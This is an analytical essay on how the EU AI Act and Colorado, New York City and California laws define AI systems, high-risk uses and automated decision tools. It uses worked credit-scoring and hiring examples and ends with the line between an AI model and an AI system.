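A lender in Porto fits 500 small decision trees to the same kind of records. Each tree applies a few yes-or-no tests and raises or lowers the score slightly. Each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. For this applicant, the trees also add up to −1. The lender uses the same conversion and cut-off, and refuses her too.

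If regression is outside the definition, only the Porto lender has an AI system. That system is high-risk because the Act's annex of high-risk uses includes systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score". The lender built the tool for its own use, so it is both provider and deployer. It has the same kind of provider's duties as Dunmore, and it must also assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights and explain refusals to applicants who ask. The Lyon lender has none of these duties under the Act. The 2021 draft would have covered both lenders because it listed statistical approaches by name.

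Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission's guidelines exclude systems based on logistic regression. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) also write in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that the guidelines explicitly list linear and logistic regression as examples of non-AI systems.

ICCL reads the same passage more narrowly. The passage appears under a heading about improving mathematical optimisation, and the Commission goes on to contrast tools that make a computation run better with tools that adjust a decision-making model. On this reading, the definition excludes a system that speeds up a regression but covers one that uses regression to make decisions about people. ICCL also points out that, under recital 12, a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling". The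 Commission concedes that the excluded models can infer, yet says they do not go beyond basic data processing.

ICCL has the better argument. The Lyon lender's formula learned its coefficients from data, which fits recital 12's description of machine learning, and nothing in the Act exempts a model for being simple. But a national authority that follows the broader reading would probably not act against the lender until a court rejected that reading.

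Under the performance test, the Porto lender could also claim to be outside the definition if regression counts as a basic statistical rule and predicts defaults as well as the 500 trees do. The argument would probably fail, since the Commission's examples of such rules are much cruder, such as always predicting the average. But DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reports that financial firms still struggle to decide which of their systems are AI and where each one begins and ends. They also worry that a later modification could bring an exempt system into scope.

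### Whether simple tools need the same rules

The basic objection to defining AI systems by technique is that the applicant loses the loan either way. If the past records reflect discrimination, the Lyon lender's formula can reproduce it just as the decision trees can.

The case for treating the lenders differently depends on which risks the Act is meant to address. The European Parliament and Council list bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. A formula with three inputs can be biased, but it is predictable and anyone can read it. This is a reason to give the Lyon lender lighter duties, perhaps on data quality and testing, but not to exempt it from all duties.

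Defenders of a narrow definition reply that other laws already cover such tools and give the refused applicant in Lyon some protection. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing, whatever mathematical method is used. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit also gives borrowers a right to an explanation and human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

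These laws mostly help a person after a decision, while the AI Act requires the provider to test and document a high-risk system before anyone uses it. Bank capital rules require checks on some credit models, but mainly to keep banks solvent. The reply is therefore partly right for lending. It is weaker for a town hall that uses a simple formula to select benefit claimants for investigation, because consumer credit law does not apply and an official may formally make each decision.

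The definition also affects public algorithm registers, in which authorities list the software they use. The AI Act sets up an EU database of high-risk systems, and a 2025 proposal for a German national register adopts the Act's definition. Peljto and colleagues repeat a warning from a survey of 34 registers in the EU that if the definition leaves out rule-based automation, simple scoring and eligibility tools would be missing from the EU database and from any national register that copies its scope. A register would then list a town's chatbot but omit the formula used to flag citizens for fraud checks.

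A register does not have to use the Act's definition, however, and could list every system that makes or supports decisions about people. The definition may not be the biggest problem. In one Dutch study that Peljto and colleagues cite, more than half of municipalities had registered nothing.

### How an AI system becomes high-risk

A company that makes or uses an AI system, such as a spam filter, usually has few duties under the Act. The European Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems "will not be subject to any regulatory requirements" under it. This slightly overstates the case, because every provider and deployer must support its staff's understanding of AI. Other obligations apply only if a system does something the Act bans, falls into a high-risk category or requires a notice to users, as chatbots and deepfake generators do.

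A system can become high-risk in two ways. First, it is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself such a product, and product safety law requires an independent body to assess the product. Second, it can be high-risk because of a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

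The Commission can add uses to Annex III by itself, within limits set by the Act, although the legislators refused it similar control over the list of techniques. The power over uses is easier to defend because the Commission must tie any addition to a risk of harm, and the new use must still involve an AI system.

According to DLA Piper, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems interpret the credit entry as covering mortgages and ordinary loans but not premium credit cards or special loans, such as those for leisure. Fraud detection systems are exempt only if detecting fraud is their main purpose. A tool that calculates how much capital a bank must hold against its loans is typically excluded, provided the bank does not also use it to score borrowers. The law firm William Fry notes that a system that scores individuals is high-risk whatever else it does. The Commission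 would exclude a check on a company's owner who backs a loan to the company, because the company is the main beneficiary.

Article 6(3) lets some systems out again. A system on the Annex III list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate applications
- it improves the result of work a person has already completed
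- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a human assessment
- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things like a person's finances, health or behaviour. Credit scoring does this, so the Porto lender cannot use the exception. Dunmore cannot use it either, because its tool evaluates each applicant's suitability for a job.

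The provider decides whether the exception applies. It must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale, register the system in the EU database and show the assessment to authorities on request. The European Commission says a provider cannot obtain the exception simply by requiring a person to approve the output. High-risk systems must already have human oversight, so it would make little sense for that oversight to exempt them from high-risk status.

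### Designing a product to escape the definition

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sets out how companies might practise "avoision" under the AI Act. Lawyers use the word for conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. The paper includes only strategies that obey the letter of the law, defeat its purpose and save money.

Two of the strategies involve arguing that a product falls outside the definition of an AI system. A company could add a "human veneer", presenting the model's output as advice that a person is free to ignore, and then argue that the system lacks autonomy. Or it could use "reverse AI washing", wrapping a model in conventional software and describing the whole product as rule-based. For example, a model could generate a dataset in advance, which the product then searches by keyword.

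Leaving the final decision to a person probably would not take a system outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. The definition lists "recommendations" among the outputs, and the European Commission gives the example of a system that suggests which candidate to hire and leaves the decision to people. Adding rules around a model also seems unlikely to avoid the definition if the model still runs, because the model remains an AI system inside the larger product. The Commission would assess the linked parts of a high-risk product together anyway.

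The lookup table is a harder case because no model is running by the time a customer uses the product, and an inspector would see only a database. The Commission's guidelines address this by counting inference that took place while the company was building the system. But the authority would first have to find out how the company had produced the table.

A company might instead accept that its product is an AI system and try to exploit the Act's exemptions and categories. It might describe commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts, or market a teaching tool as a general-purpose model with education as only one of its uses. It might also run a model outside the EU and have a person there pass on a decision to customers in the EU. The legislators partly foresaw this last strategy, since the Act covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU.

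Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they found little documented avoidance of the Act, which was still new when they wrote. They rely largely on precedents from other fields. For example, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to create similar crops that fell outside the rules. The closest equivalent in lending would be for the Porto lender to replace its trees with logistic regression. If the broad reading of the guidelines is right, the new model would fall outside the Act, and the lender would not need to disguise it. Applicants would then be assessed by a model that is easier to explain but not subject to the testing and documentation the Act requires.

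### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, did not change the definition of an AI system in Article 3(1). Its main change to a definition was to "safety component", the term that determines whether AI inside a regulated product is high-risk.

The original Act defined a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function" or whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", but did not define "safety function". The European Parliament and Council thought this might make too many systems high-risk. Under their new wording, a component has a safety function only if the provider intends it to "prevent or mitigate risks" to people's health and safety or property. Under a new paragraph in Article 6, systems used solely for the non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance, automation or quality control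 are not safety components.

Suppose a lift has two AI systems. One predicts which floors will be busy and sends cars there early to shorten the wait, and the other detects whether someone is standing in the doorway. The doorway detector is plainly a safety component, while the manufacturer now has a clear argument that the scheduling system is not. But the legislators also wrote that a system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. If a fault in the scheduling system could make the lift move with its doors open, calling it a convenience feature would not help the manufacturer. The change therefore does more to help makers of harmless features than to narrow the category as a whole.

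In a related change, a product's requirement for independent assessment no longer makes its AI high-risk if the requirement exists only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

Machinery has moved to a part of the Act where only a few provisions apply directly, so the maker of an AI-controlled factory robot will mainly follow the EU's machinery regulation. The Commission must add comparable AI requirements to that regulation by August 2028. It must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that it can limit the matching duties in the AI Act.

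The Omnibus widened the Act's scope in one area by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider can break these bans without intending such use if the images are a foreseeable result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.

The start dates changed as follows:

| Rules | Original date | New date |
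|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material | none | 2 December 2026 |

The delay matters because the Act's high-risk rules cover older systems only if their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. If the Porto lender puts its trees into service in November 2027 and leaves the design alone, it could keep using them without the high-risk duties. For a product on general sale, placing one unit on the market before the deadline also exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design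 changes.

Other changes reduce the burden on companies. They must now "support the development" of their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Providers that use the Article 6(3) exception must still register, but with less information. New definitions of small and medium-sized firms and "small mid-caps" determine who can use simpler paperwork.

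The Omnibus also brought back a list of techniques that the Commission can amend by itself. This list, the new Annex XIV, gives codes to types of AI, including expert systems, "search and optimisation" and machine learning on structured data. The codes only show which types of system an independent assessor is qualified to check, so they do not change what counts as AI. But they suggest that the legislators regard some search and optimisation software as AI, and a lawyer could cite them against a broad reading of the Commission's exclusions.

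## Automated decision tools in US state and city law

US states and cities that regulate automated decisions mostly define a tool by its role in a decision about a person, and its method matters much less than it does in the EU. The lender in Lyon might argue that its regression formula is not an AI system under the AI Act, but that argument would not help it in Colorado, where the law covers computation on personal data if the computation has enough influence on a loan decision. It is hard to define how much influence is enough. Colorado, New York City and California have each set a different threshold, and each has changed its threshold at least once.

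### Colorado's 2024 act

Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205 in May 2024. It applied to a "high-risk artificial intelligence system", meaning an AI system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one that significantly affected a person's access to services or opportunities such as jobs, loans, housing and medical care.

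The act defined "substantial factor" loosely. An AI system's output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome. A match score that a recruiter glanced at could meet this definition even if it didn't change the decision.

The original Colorado AI Act imposed heavier duties than the law that replaced it. Deployers had to use reasonable care, which they could show by having a risk management programme that followed NIST's framework, according to the law firm Goodwin in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*. Developers had to document how they had tested their systems and managed their data.

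According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, Polis complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act and soon formed a working group to revise it. The company xAI also sued to block it. The act never took effect, and on 14 May 2026 Polis signed its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which applies to decisions from 1 January 2027.

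### What the 2026 act covers

The new act's broad definition of "automated decision-making technology" does not mention AI, learning, autonomy or inference. *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, by Levi and Ghaemmaghami of the law firm Skadden, suggests that the legislature left out "AI" and "high risk" so that nobody could label the statute an AI law. The employment law firm Littler notes in *Colorado Amends Its Artificial Intelligence Law* that the definition covers many tools that employers used long before the recent boom in AI.

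The technology is "covered", and so brings duties with it, only if someone uses it to "materially influence" a consequential decision. This test has two parts, and a tool must meet both:

- its output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning more than a trivial one
- its output "affects the outcome", for example by ranking, scoring or recommending, or by otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

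Incidental, trivial and clerical uses do not count. The decision must concern education, employment, buying or renting a home, financial services, insurance, health care, or essential government services and benefits.

The Colorado General Assembly excluded 14 everyday technologies from the act, such as calculators and firewalls, along with certain chatbots and tools that only summarize or organize information. The act therefore doesn't cover a program that condenses each CV to a paragraph, though it probably covers one that sorts CVs by suitability. The legislature also excluded classes of activity, including advertising, content moderation, routine scheduling and fraud prevention.

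The exclusion for summaries covers tools that present information "for human review of administrative processing", which may not include reading job applications. Goodwin quotes the phrase with "or" in place of "of", which makes better sense but is not what the act says. The difference may matter little, because a separate exclusion covers summaries for human review if the system produces no score, ranking or other inference that materially influences the decision.

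Lawyers also disagree about which applicants the act protects. Littler reads it as excluding job applicants who live outside Colorado. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks it can include non-residents, because the definition of "consumer" covers any individual whom a business evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado. A woman in Wyoming who applies for a job in Denver would fit that definition. But if it includes her, it is hard to see why it also refers to "a job applicant who is a Colorado resident".

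The legislature dropped the requirements for impact assessments and risk policies, the duty of reasonable care, the public website statement and the general duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. Developers must still give deployers documents on a tool's intended uses, training data and known limits. Deployers must provide notice, explanation and human review, and let people correct wrong data. Levi and Ghaemmaghami describe human review as new, but the 2024 act already required it on appeal where it was technically feasible.

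### Whether the influence test became easier to meet

Goodwin suggests that the new act "may even lower" the influence a tool needs before the law applies, because "substantial factor" probably set a higher bar than "non-de minimis factor". If so, Colorado made its law easier to trigger but cut the duties it imposes. *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, an article on the legal news site Mondaq, took the opposite view of the working group's draft. It considered "materially influence" the higher bar, because the old test required a system to do little more than assist with a decision.

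Mondaq has the better argument, because Goodwin's comparison relies on the ordinary meanings of both phrases, and the 2024 act defined "substantial factor" so broadly that almost any relevant output could satisfy it. The new test also requires that the output actually affect the outcome, while the old one required only that it be capable of doing so. If a recruiter settles on a candidate after an interview, then opens the tool and finds that its score agrees, the 2024 act arguably applied because the score could have altered the outcome. It is much harder to claim that the score affected the outcome, as the new test requires.

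The new act lists ranking and scoring as ways of affecting an outcome, so the difference is smaller than this example suggests. A ranking that determines whom the recruiter interviews first could count as affecting the outcome even if she might have hired the same person without it.

Coverage grew, but mostly through changes to other definitions. The technology no longer has to be AI. A decision needs only to "relate to" access to a job or a loan, whereas the 2024 act required a legal or similarly significant effect. The legislature also removed exemptions for banks and credit unions. Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless calls the new scope "significantly narrower", citing the excluded technologies and low-stakes uses. That may be true for some software companies, but the law now covers a bank that scores borrowers in cases where it previously might not have.

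Most of the lost duties applied before a company made any decision, such as the duty to check a tool for discrimination. Goodwin expects many companies to keep doing this work. The new act divides responsibility for discrimination between developer and deployer according to fault, and it voids most contract terms that shift one side's liability to the other, so both have a reason to keep evidence that they took care. The prediction is plausible for a large software vendor with many customers, but less convincing for a small employer, which may reasonably expect that few rejected applicants will find enough evidence to sue.

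### A recruiter who has seen the score

The act lets the attorney general write rules on what "materially influence" means. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards for when a factor is de minimis. Under the first, a factor is de minimis only if its impact is "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under the second, a factor is de minimis if it is "not a substantial factor", and it may count as de minimis if other information played a significantly larger role.

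Suppose Dunmore, the Dublin company with the CV-ranking tool, sells it to an employer in Denver. The employer marks applicants out of 100. Dunmore's score makes up 30% of the mark, and an interview and a work sample make up 35% each. One applicant gets 80 for the interview, 80 for the work sample and 40 from the tool:

0.35 × 80 + 0.35 × 80 + 0.30 × 40 = 68

The pass mark is 70, so the employer rejects her. If the tool had given her 50, she would have passed with 71.

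The first standard clearly covers the tool, since nearly a third of the mark is more than trivial. Under the second, the employer could argue that the interview and work sample played a significantly larger role because together they made up 70% of the mark. The tool's score would then count as de minimis, even though a slightly higher one would have got her through.

The department adopted the second standard in an October draft. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, welcomed the choice in Crenshaw (2026), *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. Consumer groups led by the privacy organization EPIC wanted stronger rules. The standard fits the statute badly because the legislature removed the words "substantial factor", and the department brought them back without the loose definition that had made them easy to satisfy.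 Many factors are more than trivial but well short of substantial, so a court could find that the rule covers less than the act does.

The department offset this with a presumption. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, reports that the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November but that they were not yet final in early December. Under the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, a score or ranking is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if the employer reviewed that score or ranking before or during the process. In one example from the rules, a hiring manager studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of that review, whereas a manager who just hires the top-ranked candidate cannot.

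To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person who made the decision analysed substantial information other than the score, and had the time, expertise and authority to do so. The Denver employer has a reasonable chance of showing this because it has interview notes and a marked work sample. But if its recruiter had to follow the total mechanically, she had no authority to decide otherwise.

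Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. The October draft applied it whenever the decision was consistent with the tool's output, even if a trained reviewer had reached the same conclusion independently. The objection has some force, because a good tool and a good reviewer will often agree. Still, it makes sense for the employer to produce the evidence, because only the employer knows how its staff used the score and a rejected applicant can't find out. The department seems to have responded in a way the Chamber would not have wanted. In the passages Staney quotes, the presumption no longer requires the decision to agree with the score, and departing from the score is only one way to rebut it.

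Crenshaw also wanted the department to confirm that fixed "if-then" cut-offs fall outside the act, on the grounds that they involve no discretion. The statute does not support this, because its definition does not require discretion and a program that rejects everyone below a set grade computes a classification from personal data.

The rules can also widen the act's scope. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the department counts loan servicing and debt collection as financial services. Software that decides which late borrowers may pay in instalments could therefore be covered, even if the lender approved the loans years earlier.

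Staney lists other deadlines for covered tools in addition to the 30-day deadline for an explanation. An employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information and 10 days to confirm a request for human review. It must complete the review within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in it.

### When an employer uses a chatbot anyway

Colorado law does not count a general chatbot that answers people's questions as automated decision-making technology if it comes with a use policy that forbids its use in consequential decisions and is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for that use.

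Suppose a company in Boulder pastes 60 CVs into such a chatbot and asks for the best five candidates, although the policy forbids it. The company interviews those five and rejects the other 55 unread. The chatbot influenced the outcome, but the act supports two readings of who is responsible.

On one reading, the employer is "a person" who intended the chatbot for a consequential decision. The first condition then fails, so the chatbot becomes covered technology and the employer is its deployer, with all of a deployer's duties. The chatbot's maker might technically be a developer, since it offers a technology that is now covered, but in practice only the employer is accountable. A developer must provide documents only for uses it marketed, configured, contracted, sold or licensed the technology for, and in a discrimination case it is not liable for uses it neither intended nor promoted.

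On the other reading, the exclusion depends only on how the maker presents its product. If the maker's marketing and use policy met the exclusion's requirements, the chatbot would stay outside the definition however customers used it. The employer would then have deployed nothing that the act covers, and neither company would owe the 55 applicants a notice or an explanation, even though the employer had broken the chatbot's terms of use.

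Two arguments support the second reading. The 2024 act also excluded chatbots and other everyday technologies, "unless" they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, but the 2026 act has no such proviso for chatbots. Courts are also reluctant to treat part of a statute as pointless, and the first reading gives the exclusion little effect, because the act already does not cover technology that nobody uses in a consequential decision.

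The first reading is still the better one. The legislature wrote "by a person" here, whereas in the section on liability it wrote "by the developer" when it meant the developer's intentions. An employer can configure a chatbot or contract for its use just as a maker can. The exclusion also covers technology that gives information to consumers, which awkwardly describes a recruiter's screening tool. The act expressly preserves a deployer's liability for using technology in ways its developer did not intend, at least where the developer met its own documentation duties. A short rule or amendment could remove the doubt.

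Even on this reading, the 55 applicants may learn little. A deployer must pass on details such as the tool's version and the sources of its data only to the extent that it receives the necessary information from the developer, and the chatbot's maker has no duty to provide any. The maker does not acquire a duty by discovering that employers ignore its policy, because its awareness of a use matters only when that use is consistent with the one it intended. The act therefore gives the maker little reason to look for violations, though it does have a reason to watch its sales staff, since it could lose the exclusion over one campaign about screening candidates faster.

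If Dunmore builds a ranking product on the chatbot and sells it to the Boulder company, Dunmore is a developer because it sells a covered tool. The rules on modified tools support the same conclusion. The Boulder company is the deployer.

The act also leaves unclear who the deployer is when a staffing agency runs the tool, deals with the applicants and sends the employer a shortlist. It defines a deployer as a business that "deploys" covered technology but does not define the verb. In its August notice, the Department of Law asked the public whether the agency or the employer should bear the duties. The employer makes the final decision, but the agency is often the only one that knows who was rejected before the shortlist.

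Discrimination law applies however the definition is read. An applicant whom the chatbot rejected because of her race could still sue the employer if she knew enough to suspect discrimination.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. It covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score, if employers use that output to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions on hiring or promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias by sex, race and ethnicity within the year before use. It must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

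The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed the law considerably when it wrote the rules. A tool substantially assists or replaces discretion only if the employer does one of three things:

- relies on the output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

In ordinary English, a tool can assist a decision substantially without being the most important factor in it. Under the rules, an employer that weights the score at 40% and the interview and work sample at 30% each needs an audit. The Denver employer's weights of 30%, 35% and 35% would not require one in New York, even when the score determines the outcome for an applicant. Many employers use no numerical weights and can easily say that the recruiter's judgment counted for more.

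For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might, looking for evidence of compliance. The students found 18 bias audits and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit.

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have used them in ways the rules don't cover. Each employer decides whether its own tool is covered, and it does not have to publish its conclusion or reasoning. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

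The New York State Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, gives better evidence of how the city agency enforces the law. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. Of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% did not reach the right place.

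The definition was the same in both reviews, so it cannot explain why one found a single case and the other found 17. Weak enforcement probably explains most of the difference, although the auditors' cases were only potential violations. Enforcement cannot explain the gap between the law's wording and the rules, which would let an employer avoid an audit even if the city inspected every company. Neither study measures how many employers the definition exempts. Researchers would need to know which tools companies use and how recruiters weigh the results, and no public record contains that information.

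The two problems also reinforce each other. An inspector can check in minutes whether a company has posted an audit, but needs to know how its recruiters make decisions before calling a missing audit a violation. Colorado's presumption makes this easier because the employer has to supply the evidence. Even so, only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice and review duties, and must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation if it can be fixed. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee.

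Colorado also chose not to require bias audits. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Joins States Favoring AI Disclosure Over Audit Mandates* (2026) describes a wider move among states from audits towards disclosure.

### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy agency wrote the state's rules on automated decisions. A 2024 draft covered technology that replaced human decisions and technology that "substantially facilitated" them, for example by supplying a key factor. The agency removed the second category in 2025 after businesses strongly opposed it. The final rules, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making.

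Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business substantially replaces human judgment when it uses an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, they must know how to interpret the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every recommendation without reading it would not count, but one who studies the file probably would, even if they then follow the score in almost every case.

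The four definitions produce different results for the same hiring tool:

| Definition | Tool rejects low scorers and nobody reads their applications | Score counts for 40%, more than any other factor | Score counts for 30%, less than the interview or work sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado, 2026 act and rules | Covered | Presumed covered | Presumed covered, but easier to rebut |
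| New York City | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| California | Covered | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement is genuine | Not covered if the recruiter's involvement is genuine |

California's rules also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or personal information from 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's law has no minimum size and covers nonprofits.

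People covered by California's narrower definition get stronger rights. A business must tell them in advance how the technology works, and must generally let them opt out of it or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Colorado's act covers many more decisions, but it gives no right to opt out and mostly requires the deployer to explain decisions afterwards.

A job applicant in California may not get the opt-out either. An employer need not offer it if the employer uses the tool solely to assess ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. Dunmore's customers would probably rely on this exception, but they would need evidence that the ranking works, so they might still have to test it.

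## Where an AI model ends and an AI system begins

If Dunmore's ranking turned out to favour men, the bias could come from the language model, which an American supplier trained, or from the instructions and scoring rules that Dunmore wrote around it. Under the AI Act, the supplier must document its general-purpose model and tell the companies that build on it what it can and cannot do. Dunmore will have to test the finished hiring tool and provide for human oversight. If it is unclear where the model ends and the rest of the tool begins, a lawyer may not be able to establish which company broke its duty.

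The boundary also affects whether a regulator's order can work. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority restricted ChatGPT, partly because it found that OpenAI had no proper legal basis for training the underlying model on personal data. Sun and colleagues point out that the order applied to the service, even though the disputed data had already shaped the model's weights. OpenAI was responsible for both. If a separate company had run the service, it could have rewritten the privacy notices but not retrained the model.

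### Many definitions of "system", fewer of "model"

Sun and colleagues searched three academic databases for papers since 2012 that discuss what these terms mean. They screened 896 papers, kept 37, and manually reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and terms related to it. The counts are rough because definitions found in both searches were counted twice and the academic search covered only work in English.

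Many definitions of "model" describe it only as part of a system, or define a subtype without defining the base term. The AI Act, for example, defines a "general-purpose AI model" but not an "AI model". Recital 97 adds that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. A company can learn from this what it must add to a model to get a system, but not what the model itself consists of.

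### How the OECD changed its meaning

The OECD's documents, the source of much of the EU's vocabulary, don't settle the matter either. In a 2019 report, an OECD expert group described a model as "an actionable representation of all or part of the external environment". The idea came from a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which a machine that can't see everything keeps a picture of the world to help it predict what will happen. On this view, a robot vacuum cleaner's model is its map of the flat. The group used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns sensor readings into the next move.

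The OECD's 2022 classification framework still described an AI model as a representation, but its diagram replaced the label "operational logic" with "AI model". The vacuum cleaner's model was therefore its map under the text, but its decision-making part under the diagram. The framework also described models as interacting with their environment, which Sun and colleagues consider a mistake because a map doesn't move the vacuum cleaner.

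By 2024 the OECD described a model as "a core component of an AI system", the part that draws inferences from inputs to produce outputs. It gave decision trees and neural networks as examples, but it also kept the older meaning and acknowledged that "different interpretations of the word 'model' exist". Sun and colleagues think the technology drove the change. Fine-tuning makes a chatbot's network represent the text it was trained on less accurately, but nobody in the industry thinks this makes it less of a model.

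This loose usage could shift duties between companies once the word appears in a law. If "model" meant everything that turns a product's inputs into its outputs, it would include the instructions and filters that Dunmore wrote, and the American supplier might be responsible for text it had never seen.

### Drawing the line around the trained parts

For products built on neural networks, Sun and colleagues count only the weights and architecture as the model. The interface, any other components and the configuration that connects them belong only to the system. Applied to Dunmore's tool, the line falls like this:

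| Part | What it does | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and architecture | Turn text into a response | Yes |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions with every request | No |
| Temperature setting | Controls how much chance enters the choice of words | No |
| Retrieval database | Holds job descriptions that the software looks up and adds to a request | No |
| Keyword filter | Blocks responses that contain listed words | No |
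| Trained filter | Uses a small neural network to flag abusive text | Possibly |
| Fine-tuning adapter | Adjusts the weights with a small set of extra trained numbers | Yes |
| Tools, such as a calendar | Let the software book interviews | No, and they may not belong to the system either |

An applicant's CV is on neither side of the line, because it only passes through the product.

The adapter is the least obvious entry. The usual kind, low-rank adaptation, keeps the original weights unchanged and adds a correction to them. For a grid W of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an engineer might train two thin grids, B with 8 columns and A with 8 rows, and then use W + BA in place of W. The correction has 65,536 trained numbers, compared with almost 16.8 million in W. Sun and colleagues still count the adapter as part of the model, because it is useless alone and works with the original weights to produce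 a single result.

Dunmore could make its tool prefer applicants with warehouse experience by training an adapter or by adding one sentence to the system prompt. The rankings might be the same either way, but only the adapter would change the model. Whether that change would make Dunmore responsible for the model is a separate question, with its own thresholds. The line between model and system depends on how engineers build a product and has little to do with how the product behaves. An engineer can settle most cases by listing the product's files, but the line is a poor guide to danger because a short prompt can change a product's behaviour more than a long training run.

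Sun and colleagues are inconsistent about trained filters. They first allow that such a filter may be part of the model, then treat output filters in general as system components. Elsewhere, they group trained parts into one model when the parts produce a single result together and can't do so separately. That test suggests a filter is better seen as a second, smaller model inside the system, because it can check text from any source.

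Companies also blur the line by selling more than weights under the name "model". OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 but a "system card" for GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same switch between Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7. Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filters. Sun and colleagues argue that a company that sells a model bundled with other components should keep a model provider's duties. This fits the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists input and output filters among the ways a model provider can reduce serious risks. A model provider may thus meet its duties partly with components outside the model.

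### California's "model" is a "system"

California's SB 53 does not separate models from systems in its opening definition. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53* (2025), defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", with more or less autonomy, that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs" that influence its surroundings. This is close to the OECD's definition of an AI system, except that it adds the words "engineered or" and omits a list of example outputs. Read literally, the California definition makes Dunmore's whole hiring tool a "model".

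Most companies, including Dunmore, train no frontier models, so they have no duties under SB 53 whether "model" means the weights or the entire product.

Whether a "model" can be a system could matter to the largest developers. Suppose a company trains two general models with 6 × 10^25 operations each and sells them as a single product. Neither model reaches the law's threshold of 10^26, but together they took 1.2 × 10^26. If a "model" can be a system, a lawyer could argue that the product is a frontier model. But the rest of the law suggests otherwise. To "deploy" a frontier model includes offering it for "combination with other software", which makes sense only if the model is separate from that software. A court would probably apply the threshold to each model separately.

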